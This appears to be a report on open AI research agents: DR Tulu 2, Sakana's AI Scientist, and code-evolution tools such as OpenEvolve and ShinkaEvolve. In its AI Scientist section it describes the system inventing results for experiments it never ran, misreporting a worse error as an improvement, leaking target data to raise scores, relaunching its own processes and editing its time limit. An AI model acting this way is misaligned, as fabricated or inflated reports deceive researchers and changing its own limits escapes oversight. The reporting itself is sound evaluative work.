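Here f is the number of times the word appears on the page, L is the page's length and L̄ is the average page length. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter. IDF is larger for rarer words. In a collection of a million pages, a word found on 1,000 of them has an IDF of about 6.9, while one found on half of them has an IDF of about 0.7, so a match on the rarer word counts ten times as much. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. With k = 1.2 and a page of average length, the rest of the formula gives 1 for a word that appears once and only 1.96 for one that appears ten times.

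An ordinary computer can do this arithmetic very quickly, without a language model. But BM25 only matches words, so a query about "heart attacks" won't find a page that uses only "myocardial infarction", which a commercial search engine would probably find. Ai2 therefore had to test whether an agent trained with this cruder tool could search the real web.

The savings were very large. In Ai2's experiments, search fees came to $17.52 in simulation and $4,548 on the live web, about 260 times as much. The remaining $17.52 probably paid for collecting the pages in advance. Neither figure includes the processors that run and train the model. An attempt spent an average of 0.8 seconds waiting for search results in simulation, compared with 186 seconds on the live web. (Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026) gives these as the waits for one search, but Ai2 gives them per attempt. With 100 searches in an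 attempt, 186 seconds is a little under two seconds each.)

### Longer attempts

Because searches were cheap, Ai2 could let each attempt run longer. It trained DR Tulu 2 with a context window of 128,000 tokens and up to 150 tool calls per attempt. Ai2 says that earlier open agents had at most half as much context during training, and that some could make only 10 tool calls.

An agent that uses all 150 calls has on average only about 850 tokens for each call, its result and the accompanying thought, so it has to read selectively. Goodtech reports that DR Tulu 2 explores web pages through a terminal with standard commands such as `grep`, which prints the lines that contain a given phrase, and `head`, which prints the beginning of a file. The original ReAct agent searched for phrases in Wikipedia articles in a similar way. Tongyi DeepResearch and QUEST instead use a second language model to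 extract the useful parts of a page. DR Tulu 2 does not, so its users have one fewer service to pay for or depend on.

An experiment by another team illustrates how much the available space can matter. *Octopus* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that Ai2 used, also with local BM25 search. Its window held 32,768 tokens, of which 2,048 were reserved for the answer, and each search returned ten passages of 512 tokens. The number of searches that fit is

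(32,768 − 2,048) / (10 × 512) = 6

A single agent filled its context window within five or six turns, and its accuracy levelled off at about 25% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. When *Octopus* divided the work among several agents, accuracy reached 49.6%. DR Tulu 2 scored 53.1% as a single agent with a much larger window. Its training and tools also differed, so the larger window doesn't explain all of the improvement, but a small model evidently does much better when it has room to keep searching.

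### The lead over Tongyi DeepResearch

DR Tulu 2 learned through reinforcement learning alone, without imitating trajectories from a stronger model. Goodtech reports that it averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks of web, financial and scientific research. Ai2 reports that this is 9.7 points above Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch with a page summariser. DR Tulu 2 also scored more than 8 points above an agent built on Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super.

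Part of the lead might come from the newer base model, Qwen3.5-4B. Le Fil IA, a French news site whose articles are written by AI agents, gives that model's average before training as 30.8. If that figure is right, the base model alone can't explain the result, because it started 8.8 points behind Tongyi DeepResearch and Ai2's training added 18.5 points.

The choice of benchmarks may have helped Ai2's agent. Ai2 built three training environments, for the general web, finance and science, and the ten benchmarks cover the same three areas. Alibaba had no particular reason to prepare its agent for financial research. Practice in a field should make an agent more useful there, but it also means the 9.7 points don't measure general searching skill alone.

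Ai2 also claims the best results among open agents on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception is BrowseComp-Plus, where Le Fil IA reports that the leading agent scored 53.6%. That is half a point more than Ai2's agent, or about four of the benchmark's 830 questions, so the two are effectively tied. Ai2's claim also depends on which agents it included in the comparison. Ai2 calls Tongyi DeepResearch the strongest open baseline, but that agent was over 14 months old by then, and both OpenSeeker-v2 and Glasseek had since reported higher scores on the original BrowseComp.

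### From the simulation to the live web

Ai2 says the agent's training transferred to the live web with "no observed sim-to-real gap". Both French reports describe the main evidence. Agents trained in simulation averaged 38.2 when they searched the real web, compared with 35.4 for agents trained on the real web.

This is good evidence that local training reduces performance little or not at all. It may even improve performance, because a stored page always loads, but the 2.8-point advantage could also be chance. Measuring the gap between the two settings directly would require running the same agent on the same questions in both, whereas this comparison runs two sets of agents in one setting.

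Both averages are also far below the released model's 49.3, so the agents in this comparison probably had less training or were tested on different benchmarks. Longer runs could still produce a difference between the two kinds of training, for instance if the model learned habits that suit BM25 but not a commercial search engine. This is less of a worry because DR Tulu 2 had a full training run in simulation and still scored well.

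### What a search provider can still control

As long as reinforcement learning depended on commercial search, search companies had some power over who could train a research agent. They could raise prices for heavy users, slow their queries, forbid training in their terms or close accounts. A training run would also be fairly easy to notice, since one customer would send millions of queries and repeat many of them as the model retried the same questions.

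DR-Anything greatly weakens this power. Developers now need a search provider only to collect the pages, if at all, and $17.52 worth of requests looks like any small customer's activity. A team can skip even this step by using Ai2's environments, which the institute released along with the model weights and training software and which no search company can withdraw.

Other projects also run their training searches on local machines. *Octopus* used a public collection of 14.9 million documents. *Search From the Start* (2026) adds search to pretraining, when a model first learns from large amounts of text, and uses a BM25 index of 134 million web documents in place of the live web. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trains search agents on about 55,000 questions set in fictional worlds, so it needs no real web pages. A search provider that refused to serve one laboratory would therefore do little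 to stop this kind of training.

Once trained, the agents still need the live web to answer questions about current events or obscure pages. When *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested the original DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, both used the commercial services Serper and Jina. DR Tulu also searched for papers through Semantic Scholar, which Ai2 runs. Any of these services can record queries, charge for them or refuse them.

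This gives a provider some control over how people use an agent, but less than it had over training. The study allowed each agent at most 15 tool calls per question, and a person who asks a few such questions a day is hard to tell apart from other customers. Users can also change providers. The software released with the original DR Tulu lets them connect local search or a specialised database instead, so an agent that searches only a private collection of papers doesn't need a search company.

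Adapting an agent to a new subject may not take much data either. In Ai2's experiments, as few as 100 questions were enough to improve performance on a new research task. QUEST used 8,161 tasks, though improving an agent is much easier than teaching it to do research in the first place. A group with a good collection of documents in its own field could plausibly write 100 questions in a few days, and its choice of documents would determine which field the agent gets better at.

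## Sakana's AI Scientist and the release of its code

The agents described so far look up what other people have found. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers in Britain and Canada, also proposes hypotheses, tests them in experiments and writes papers about the results. It works in machine learning, where an experiment usually needs only a computer. Outsiders did not have to copy it, because its makers published the code of the first version in August 2024 and of the second in April 2025. The case therefore shows what happens when a developer gives a research system away.

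### From a template to a finished paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, a scaffold around existing language models. A person first supplies a template, which contains a small working experiment, plotting code and an empty paper layout. The first of the three templates trains a small language model on texts such as the works of Shakespeare. The second concerns diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The third concerns "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to get unseen examples right long after it has mastered its training examples.

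The system then goes through five steps:

1. **Ideas.** The model proposes a change to the template and a plan for testing it, and rates the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. It sees its earlier ideas, so it can build on them.
2. **Novelty check.** It searches Semantic Scholar and the web, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
3. **Experiments.** Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the template's code and runs up to five experiments in sequence. If one crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. It takes notes after each experiment and uses them to plan the next.
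4. **Writing.** Aider fills in the paper section by section from its notes and plots. The system then searches for related work in up to 20 rounds.
5. **Review.** A program built on GPT-4o scores the paper by the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Lu and colleagues examined one of the resulting papers. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had proposed splitting a diffusion model's network into two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail. It wrote working code, and the main results in the paper matched the experimental logs. The error fell from 0.989 to 0.862 on one dataset but rose from 0.090 to 0.093 on another, and the paper reported the increase as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong processors, because the model had no access to that information. The automated reviewer rejected the paper with a score of 5 out of 10, but only partly caught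 its real flaws. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

Other papers had worse problems. Some ideas for the language-model template improved their scores by leaking information about the text the model was supposed to predict. When an early prompt required certain follow-up experiments in every paper, the system sometimes invented a whole table of results for experiments it had not run. Lu and colleagues advised readers to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take their content at face value.

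The system ran with four different models. These are the results for the diffusion template:

| Model | Ideas | Completed papers | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 38 | 3.82 | about $250 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 16 | 3.70 | about $300 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 31 | 3.32 | about $10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 21 | 2.30 | about $120 |

Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 a paper. In these runs it ranged from about 32 cents with DeepSeek Coder to about $19 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o often failed to produce a paper that compiled. DeepSeek Coder and Llama have public weights, so from the day of the release a user could run the whole pipeline without a closed model, though the papers these two models wrote often lacked sections or results. Llama wrote the worst papers but was the most convenient to use, because other providers kept limiting the team's requests.

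The 2024 paper claims that the system can write papers that exceed the acceptance threshold of a top conference, as judged by the system's own reviewer. The average accepted NeurIPS paper scores about 6. Across the 12 combinations of model and template, the best score was 6, and only one combination reached it.

### A tree of experiments

The first version runs experiments in sequence, each building on the one before, so a poor early choice affects all the later ones. It also needs a person to write a new template for every topic. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *The AI Scientist-v2*. The second version starts from something like the abstract of a research proposal, writes its own starting code and explores several lines of experiment at once.

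The system keeps its experiments in a tree, where each node holds one script with its plan, results and plots. A language model writes the script and the system runs it. If the script crashes, the system marks the node "buggy". If the script runs, a second model that can interpret images inspects the plots. If that model finds a missing legend or a misleading chart, the system also marks the node buggy.

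The system then chooses several nodes to extend in parallel. With a fixed probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks the working node that a language model rates most promising, based on the node's scores, plots and how training went. Suppose the system has three first drafts of an image classifier. Draft A crashes, B gets 71% of the images right and C gets 78%. In the next round, the system might repair A and refine C, while B stays in the tree in case the other branches fail. The first version would have had only one of these drafts to work with.

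Yamada and colleagues adapted this search from AIDE, a program for machine-learning engineering that gives each node a score such as accuracy. A research project rarely has one number to maximise, so the AI Scientist relies more on a language model to assess what is worth pursuing.

The search has four stages, and the best node from each becomes the root of the next tree:

- build a minimal working experiment;
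- adjust settings such as the learning rate until training is stable on at least two datasets;
- carry out the main experiments;
- run ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributed.

At the end of each stage, the system repeats the best experiments with different random seeds so that the paper can report an average and a spread. In one run, it tested whether slowing part of a neural network's learning would stop the network from relying on misleading shortcuts. It started with images of digits in which colour was such a shortcut. In later nodes, it added other image datasets, fixed errors in the code and corrected imbalances between groups in the data.

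Yamada and colleagues claimed that version 2 "eliminates the reliance on human-authored code templates". In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the blogger lovkush read the code and found the claim literally false, because the idea stage still takes human-written code as input. But that code suits many research questions, whereas the first version's template was a complete experiment. The second version therefore still needs some human preparation, but much less than the first.

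According to Skila AI, a site that catalogues software, Sakana acknowledges that the more flexible version 2 succeeds less often than version 1 and doesn't necessarily write better papers when a good template exists. hoangyell's *AI Scientist-v2*, an outside guide to the code, puts the cost at $15 to $20 for the experiments and about $5 for the writing.

### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025 the team submitted three papers generated by version 2 to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites papers on instructive negative results. Its organisers, the conference leadership and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had agreed to the experiment. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

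One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as it had promised to do with any AI-generated paper, because the field had no settled rules for publishing such work. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The successful paper tested whether a network gets better at combining familiar parts in new ways if training discourages large changes between its internal states at successive steps. On artificial arithmetic problems, the method did not significantly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The reviewers liked that the paper reported a negative result clearly, but wanted a better explanation of why the method should have worked. Yamada and colleagues found further problems, including incorrect captions, possible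 overlap in the data and an unclear description of which part of the network the method affected.

Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* stresses that the system wrote every word of the papers and that no human modified them. However, people chose which papers to submit. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that they picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented the idea. The three submitted papers were therefore the best of a larger batch, and a typical paper from the system would probably have done worse.

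The workshop also accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If the AI papers had each had the average 70% chance, the probability of one acceptance or none would have been

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² ≈ 0.22

So the papers could have been as good as the average submission or considerably weaker. The team's own researchers judged that one of the three met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's.

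### Publication in *Nature* and a lenient reviewer

The paper covering both versions appeared in *Nature* on 25 March 2026. In its announcement, Sakana AI linked to the code for both and mentioned no third version. However, the team had updated the models in version 2 for the paper, using OpenAI's o3 for ideas and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for code. A complete run took from several hours to more than 15 hours.

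The paper's main new finding is that the AI Scientist's output improves with the models it runs on. Among models released over about two years, newer ones wrote papers that scored higher, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Larger search trees also raised the scores. But the team's automated reviewer assigned these scores, so their value depends on how well it can tell good papers from bad ones.

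The team measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the reviewer's success rates on papers that a conference accepted and on papers that it rejected:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − false rejections) + (1 − false acceptances)]

On ICLR papers from 2025, which the underlying model can't have seen in training, the automated reviewer wrongly rejected 17% of the accepted papers and wrongly accepted 52% of the rejected ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it judged correctly in each group, was therefore ½ × (0.83 + 0.48) ≈ 0.66. Human reviewers in an experiment at NeurIPS also reached 0.66, but with 52% false rejections and 17% false acceptances, the reverse of the automated reviewer's error rates.

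This matters if someone uses the automated reviewer to filter a large number of weak papers. Suppose 10 papers out of 100 deserve acceptance. At the rates above, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good. The human reviewers would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, so 24% of theirs would be good. The trend across models may well be real, since the same reviewer judged every paper, but the scores are a poor guide to whether a particular paper is good enough to publish.

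### An independent test with newer agents

A stricter test is to have an agent's work graded by people who have already researched the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so it couldn't find the answers online. Each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the problem, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

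Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for processors, and full access to the web and a computer. The $3,000 was about 200 times what Lu and colleagues spent on a paper in 2024. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the writing dense and the conclusions unsupported by the evidence.

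Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. At first the agents proposed directions similar to the human researchers'. The agents then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the weak negative results as real findings, and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after that, and both finished with more than half of the money unspent. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as the limit on the paper's length.

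The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. These reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments. A stricter automated reviewer would therefore not be enough to fix a system like the AI Scientist, which would also have to respond better to criticism.

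The study did not test Sakana's software and covers only two research questions. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own methods. But the scores were very low, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared.

The study also helps explain how a paper from a much weaker system could do well at a workshop. Ordinary reviewers have only a few hours and may not be experts on the topic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. Sakana's team disclosed its two failures, though selecting the papers beforehand had a similar effect.

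### Runaway processes and a two-hour limit

Lu and colleagues released the first version with what they called "minimal direct sandboxing", so little separated the generated code from the rest of the computer. In one run, the system wrote a command that relaunched its own script, and the number of running processes grew until a person had to step in. In another, it saved a copy of its model after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. It sometimes imported unfamiliar software libraries. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

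The last of these has a fairly ordinary explanation, although it sounds the most alarming. Chris Lu, one of the lead authors, told the technology site The Stack that the prompts had never mentioned the two-hour limit on each experiment. "It wasn't aware of the constraints we set on it," he said. The model's only information about the limit was that its scripts kept stopping, and its attempts to extend the limit failed.

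These incidents therefore suggest that a system free to edit code will remove obstacles without checking why they are there, but they are poor evidence that the model would knowingly defy an instruction. The same freedom was sometimes useful. The team had forgotten to create a results folder in one template, and the system fixed the error in every successful run.

Lu and colleagues recommended running the system in a container, an isolated environment on the computer, with limited storage and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar. The instructions for version 2 also urge users to run it in a container. According to hoangyell, version 2 can start processes, open web pages and install software during its experiments. The makers leave it to users to set up the container, and the system can produce a paper without one.

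They also described more serious dangers. A system that searches for interesting biological materials and can send orders to an automated laboratory might create a dangerous virus or poison before anybody intervened, even if its user meant no harm. A system that writes new software might produce malware. The published versions run experiments only on computers, so they could create a virus or poison only if someone connected them to a laboratory.

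### The duty to disclose

Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that anyone who uses papers or reviews largely generated by AI must label them as such. Sakana seems to have tried to make such labeling a legal requirement. hoangyell reports that version 2 is released under a custom "AI Scientist Source Code License". Skila AI reports that every paper from the system must disclose that AI created it, using wording that Sakana provides.

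The *Nature* paper contradicts this. It lists the licence for both versions as Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that puts no such duty on users and that Alibaba also chose for Tongyi DeepResearch. Sakana may have changed its terms at some point, or the paper may be mistaken. The difference matters because someone who received a copy under Apache 2.0 can generally keep using it under those terms, whatever the developer decides later.

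Even if the custom licence applies, it would be hard to enforce. Sakana could probably take action against a user it knew to be breaking the terms, but it has no easy way to find one. The system runs on the user's own machine, and the finished paper need not contain any of Sakana's code. Some early papers showed signs of how they were made, such as results labelled "Run 2" after the experimental log, but a user can easily delete these. A programmer could also avoid the licence by writing a new system from the published descriptions.

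Conferences and journals are better placed to require disclosure, because they can ask it of everyone who submits a paper, whichever program wrote it, and can withdraw a paper if the author lied. They would still struggle to detect a careful liar. Through the licence, Sakana mainly tells honest users what it expects of them.

### Arguments over the release

Open code lets outsiders check what a developer claims. lovkush could test the claim about templates only because the code was public. Sakana's team also published the first version's papers, including the bad ones, its files and logs, and the data from the workshop experiment. A company that sold the AI Scientist as a closed service could have shown only its best results. Outsiders can see how the system works and where people intervened, though they can't reproduce everything exactly because many of the results depended on closed models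 that their makers may withdraw.

Access is another argument for release. Lu and colleagues hoped that papers at $15 each would "democratize research", and a student with a suitable Nvidia processor can run the system. By May 2026 more than 5,000 people had bookmarked version 2 on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *AI-Scientist-v2 by SakanaAI*. Bookmarks indicate interest but don't measure how many people ran the program or learned from it.

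The most immediate objection is that cheap papers take up reviewers' time. Over the three templates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 83 papers for about $750, in three runs of roughly 12 hours each. That is nearly twice the 43 papers that the ICLR workshop reviewed. If each had three reviewers, as the successful workshop paper did, the batch would require 249 reviews from people who mostly work unpaid. Lu and colleagues warned of this themselves. ICLR's *The AI Scientist-v2*, a summary of a talk by Yamada, adds that checking the system's output takes a lot of time, and it calls for new norms before a possible influx of such papers.

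Publishing the code also means many people will run unpredictable programs, and some will ignore the advice about containers. The incidents Lu and colleagues reported affected only the team's own computers. A system with better models and an open internet connection could affect other people's machines too.

The release might also speed up AI research. Lu and colleagues presented this as a benefit, but it is harmful if safety work can't keep up. And if papers improve as the models do, anyone can make the public code more capable by plugging in a newer model, without further work by Sakana. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found suggest that such systems can't yet replace researchers. But an agent that does all the engineering could still save researchers a lot of time, if they choose the questions and decide when to start again.

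Keeping this code secret, however, probably would not have prevented much of this for long. The agents in the 2026 study used general-purpose scaffolds and none of Sakana's software, and later open programs for machine-learning experiments offer other alternatives. The release probably made the most difference in 2024, when few people had a working pipeline. By 2026, a user who wanted hundreds of weak papers could have asked a general agent to write the pipeline.

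## Open programs that run and improve machine-learning experiments

The AI Scientist ends each run with a paper, and someone then has to judge its quality. Other open programs produce better code, and an automatic test measures the improvement. When that code trains a language model, improving it gives a better way to build AI, so these programs are more directly relevant to AI progress than one that writes papers.

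### Propose, test and keep

Google DeepMind drew wide attention to the method with AlphaEvolve, which it announced on 14 May 2025. The user supplies a working program and an evaluator, a separate piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a program from its store and puts it in a prompt, along with its score and some other good programs.
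2. A language model writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. The system stores the new version, which can become the starting point for later changes.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness.

One common test problem is to pack 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Suppose the starting program puts one circle in the centre and two rings around it, for a total of 1.87. The model writes three variants:

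- A uses a hexagonal pattern and scores 2.18.
- B uses staggered rows and scores 2.32.
- C makes every circle in the starting arrangement 10% larger. That would give 2.06, but some circles now overlap, so the evaluator rejects it.

The simplest rule would keep B and discard the rest. But staggered rows may turn out to be a dead end, so most of these systems keep several programs and sometimes return to a weaker one. One rule that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe ranks the programs by score and picks the one with rank r with probability

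p = r^(−α) / (1^(−α) + 2^(−α) + … + n^(−α))

where n is the number of programs. With α = 1, the system picks B 55% of the time, A 27% and the starting program 18%. With α = 0 all three have the same chance, and with a very large α the system always picks B.

### What OpenEvolve reproduced

Google was already using some of AlphaEvolve's output when it announced the system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up one matrix calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The team also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

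Google kept AlphaEvolve's code private and at first planned to give access only to selected academics. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview on Google Cloud on 9 December 2025 and later added that the system had become generally available in July 2026. Google still runs the system for its customers.

An open version took six days. Asankhaya Sharma, co-founder of the software company Patched.Codes, published OpenEvolve on 20 May 2025. Sharma (2025), in *OpenEvolve*, a talk about the project, says that it began as an attempt to replicate AlphaEvolve. (The talk dates Google's paper to 18 May, four days after Google's announcement.)

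The release announcement, *OpenEvolve* (2025), gives two examples. In the circle problem, the system reached 2.634, within 0.04% of Google's reported 2.635. The scores of the valid programs in the example above come from this run, although the hexagonal pattern appeared by generation 10 and the staggered rows by generation 100. In the other example, the system had to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. Sharma already knew the answer, so this example shows that the software works but not that it can discover anything new.

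The circle result also needed human help. Sharma split the run into two phases and rewrote the prompt for the second to suggest optimisation techniques. The winning program passed the problem to a standard numerical optimiser. The announcement credits OpenEvolve with discovering this approach, but the rewritten prompt had pointed towards it.

OpenEvolve's announcement doesn't report reproducing AlphaEvolve's new method for multiplying matrices or any of its improvements to Google's data centres, chips and model training. Outsiders could hardly have repeated the improvements at Google, because they don't have Google's scheduler or Gemini's training code. OpenEvolve also relied on closed models from Google and Anthropic for the circle-packing problem, so it was an open scaffold around someone else's model, like Hugging Face's early research agent.

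Later open systems came closer to AlphaEvolve's published results. *CodeEvolve* (October 2025) reports that its system matched or beat them on five of nine problems and offers a good balance of quality and cost with open-weight models.

### ShinkaEvolve and the cost of a good solution

Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve in September 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its main claimed advantage is that it needs to test few programs (sample efficiency). Lange and colleagues report that it beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after 150 attempts, while earlier systems typically needed thousands.

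ShinkaEvolve saves attempts in three ways. It discards a new program that is nearly identical to an old one before spending a test on it. It learns during the run which language models produce the largest improvements, and calls those more often. And it chooses starting points by a rule that favours programs it has rarely tried to change:

weight = σ(λ × (F − M)) × 1 / (1 + N)

Here F is the program's score, M is the median score, and N is the number of variants the system has already made from that program. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much the score matters.

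Suppose the system has made three variants of the starting program above and then three of B, without improving on B. If λ = 10 and the median is still 2.18, B's weight is 0.80 × 1/4 = 0.20, A's is 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, and the starting program's is about 0.01. The system now picks A about 70% of the time, even though B scores higher.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether this machinery is necessary. Risi works at Sakana, and Gideoni did part of the research as an intern there. They gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Asking a model for many separate programs and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run, without favouring the best, did so on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem,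 so the ranking is uncertain, but the simple methods were clearly competitive.

They also found that ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the circle problem contains expert hints, including a suggestion to use a numerical optimiser. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge. Some of its apparent efficiency therefore came from the people who wrote the prompt.

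The experiment most relevant to AI progress concerned mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into "experts" and use only a few for each token. Training can go wrong if some experts receive almost no tokens, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. ShinkaEvolve started from a standard penalty and, in 30 rounds of training a model with 556 million parameters, found an extra term that applies only to experts receiving less than about 6% of an even share of tokens. Lange and colleagues then trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and the new penalty again did better than the standard one. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* reports an average gain in task performance of 1.73%.

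### Karpathy's overnight experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler program called autoresearch. Karpathy (2026) describes the idea as giving an agent a small but real training setup and leaving it to experiment overnight. The agent edits the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result has improved and discards it if not, then repeats the process. It runs on one graphics processor and can do about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

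Garry's List explains that only three files matter. One is fixed, one holds the roughly 630 lines of training code that the agent may change, and one contains plain-text instructions from the user. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. A faster processor gets through more text in five minutes, so users can't compare scores from different machines.

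The evidence on how well it works is mostly second-hand. Verdent, a software vendor, cites a press report that Karpathy's two-day run included 700 experiments. The blog VibecodedThis reports in *Karpathy's Autoresearch* that the agent found about 20 improvements on a 12-layer model, which also helped a 24-layer model. If both figures are right, about 3% of the experiments led to an improvement. But one processor can complete at most 576 five-minute experiments in 48 hours, so either the run used more hardware or shorter experiments, or the figures are imprecise.

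Verdent counted more than 66,000 GitHub bookmarks for the program by early April, about 13 times as many as the second AI Scientist had in May.

### Specialist agents that improve training recipes

In May 2026, Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a more thorough test, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They divided the work among agents that each specialised in one area, such as the model's architecture, its training data or the optimiser that adjusts its parameters. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent read a shared record of earlier trials, proposed a change, edited the code and submitted it for testing. People set up the tasks but did not choose or repair any trial during the search.

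The agents worked on three public training programs:

| Task | Trials | Start | Best result | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf: train a language model that fits in 16 megabytes, in 10 minutes on eight H100 processors (bits per byte, lower is better) | 900 | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12: train a 12-layer language model in 90 minutes (score on a set of language tasks, higher is better) | 200 | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% |
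| CIFAR-10 Airbench96: train an image classifier to 96% accuracy (seconds, lower is better) | 97 | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 set a new best score, or just under 4%.

The large gain on NanoChat came mainly from one discovery about the hardware. Some layers used a slow method of calculating attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. An agent switched them to a faster method, which by itself raised the score only to 0.1695. Later agents used the time saved to train on more text, and the score rose to 0.2241. That increase accounts for about 87% of the total gain. The change is useful, but developers whose program already used the faster method would gain much less.

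The agents' small gain on Parameter Golf came on top of the best public entry in the contest. Earlier work had lowered the score from 1.2244 to 1.0810, and the agents added about 6% to that improvement. One change at first made the model 2,056 bytes too large. The record included the exact excess, and in a later trial the agents kept the idea and saved enough space elsewhere.

Ning and colleagues also ran three controls on this task, with 200 trials each, and compared them with the first 200 trials of the main run:

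| Set-up | Best score | Improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with the shared record | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten identical agents with the shared record | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One agent | 1.0754 | 14 |
| Ten specialists without the record | 1.0774 | 3 |

Without the record, the specialists achieved less than half the gain and found no improvement in their last 125 trials. They also kept repeating a known mistake, exceeding the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% when they had the record. Each set-up ran only once, so the smaller differences between the other three could be due to chance.

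The team published its code, prompts, trial records and final recipes. It says the 1,500 Parameter Golf trials, including controls, used at most 4,000 H100-hours, less than QUEST's developers used for mid-training and fine-tuning. The agents combined and adapted known techniques, and Ning and colleagues say none of the agents' ideas was as new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

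### The limits of a score

All these systems need a score that takes little compute to calculate. Many research questions don't have one, and even in mathematics one can be hard to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Setting up the problem can matter more than the search. On one of Gideoni and colleagues' problems, AlphaEvolve and the other methods had lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers restated the problem, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large.

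When scores are noisy, the search selects programs that got lucky. ShinkaEvolve, for example, spent 75 rounds designing scaffolds for 30 competition mathematics problems, with three attempts at each problem. If it had tested 75 scaffolds that each had a 40% chance of solving any given problem, the standard error of each score would have been √(0.4 × 0.6 / 90) ≈ 5 percentage points, and the highest score would probably have been about 52%. When Gideoni and colleagues retested scaffolds from several automated searches on new problems, all of them did worse than a simple majority vote among the model's answers.

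The Carnegie Mellon image classifier may have a similar weakness. It passed the 96% threshold with an average of 96.008% over ten training runs. With 10,000 test images per run, that is only eight more correct classifications than required out of 100,000, so another ten runs could easily miss the threshold.

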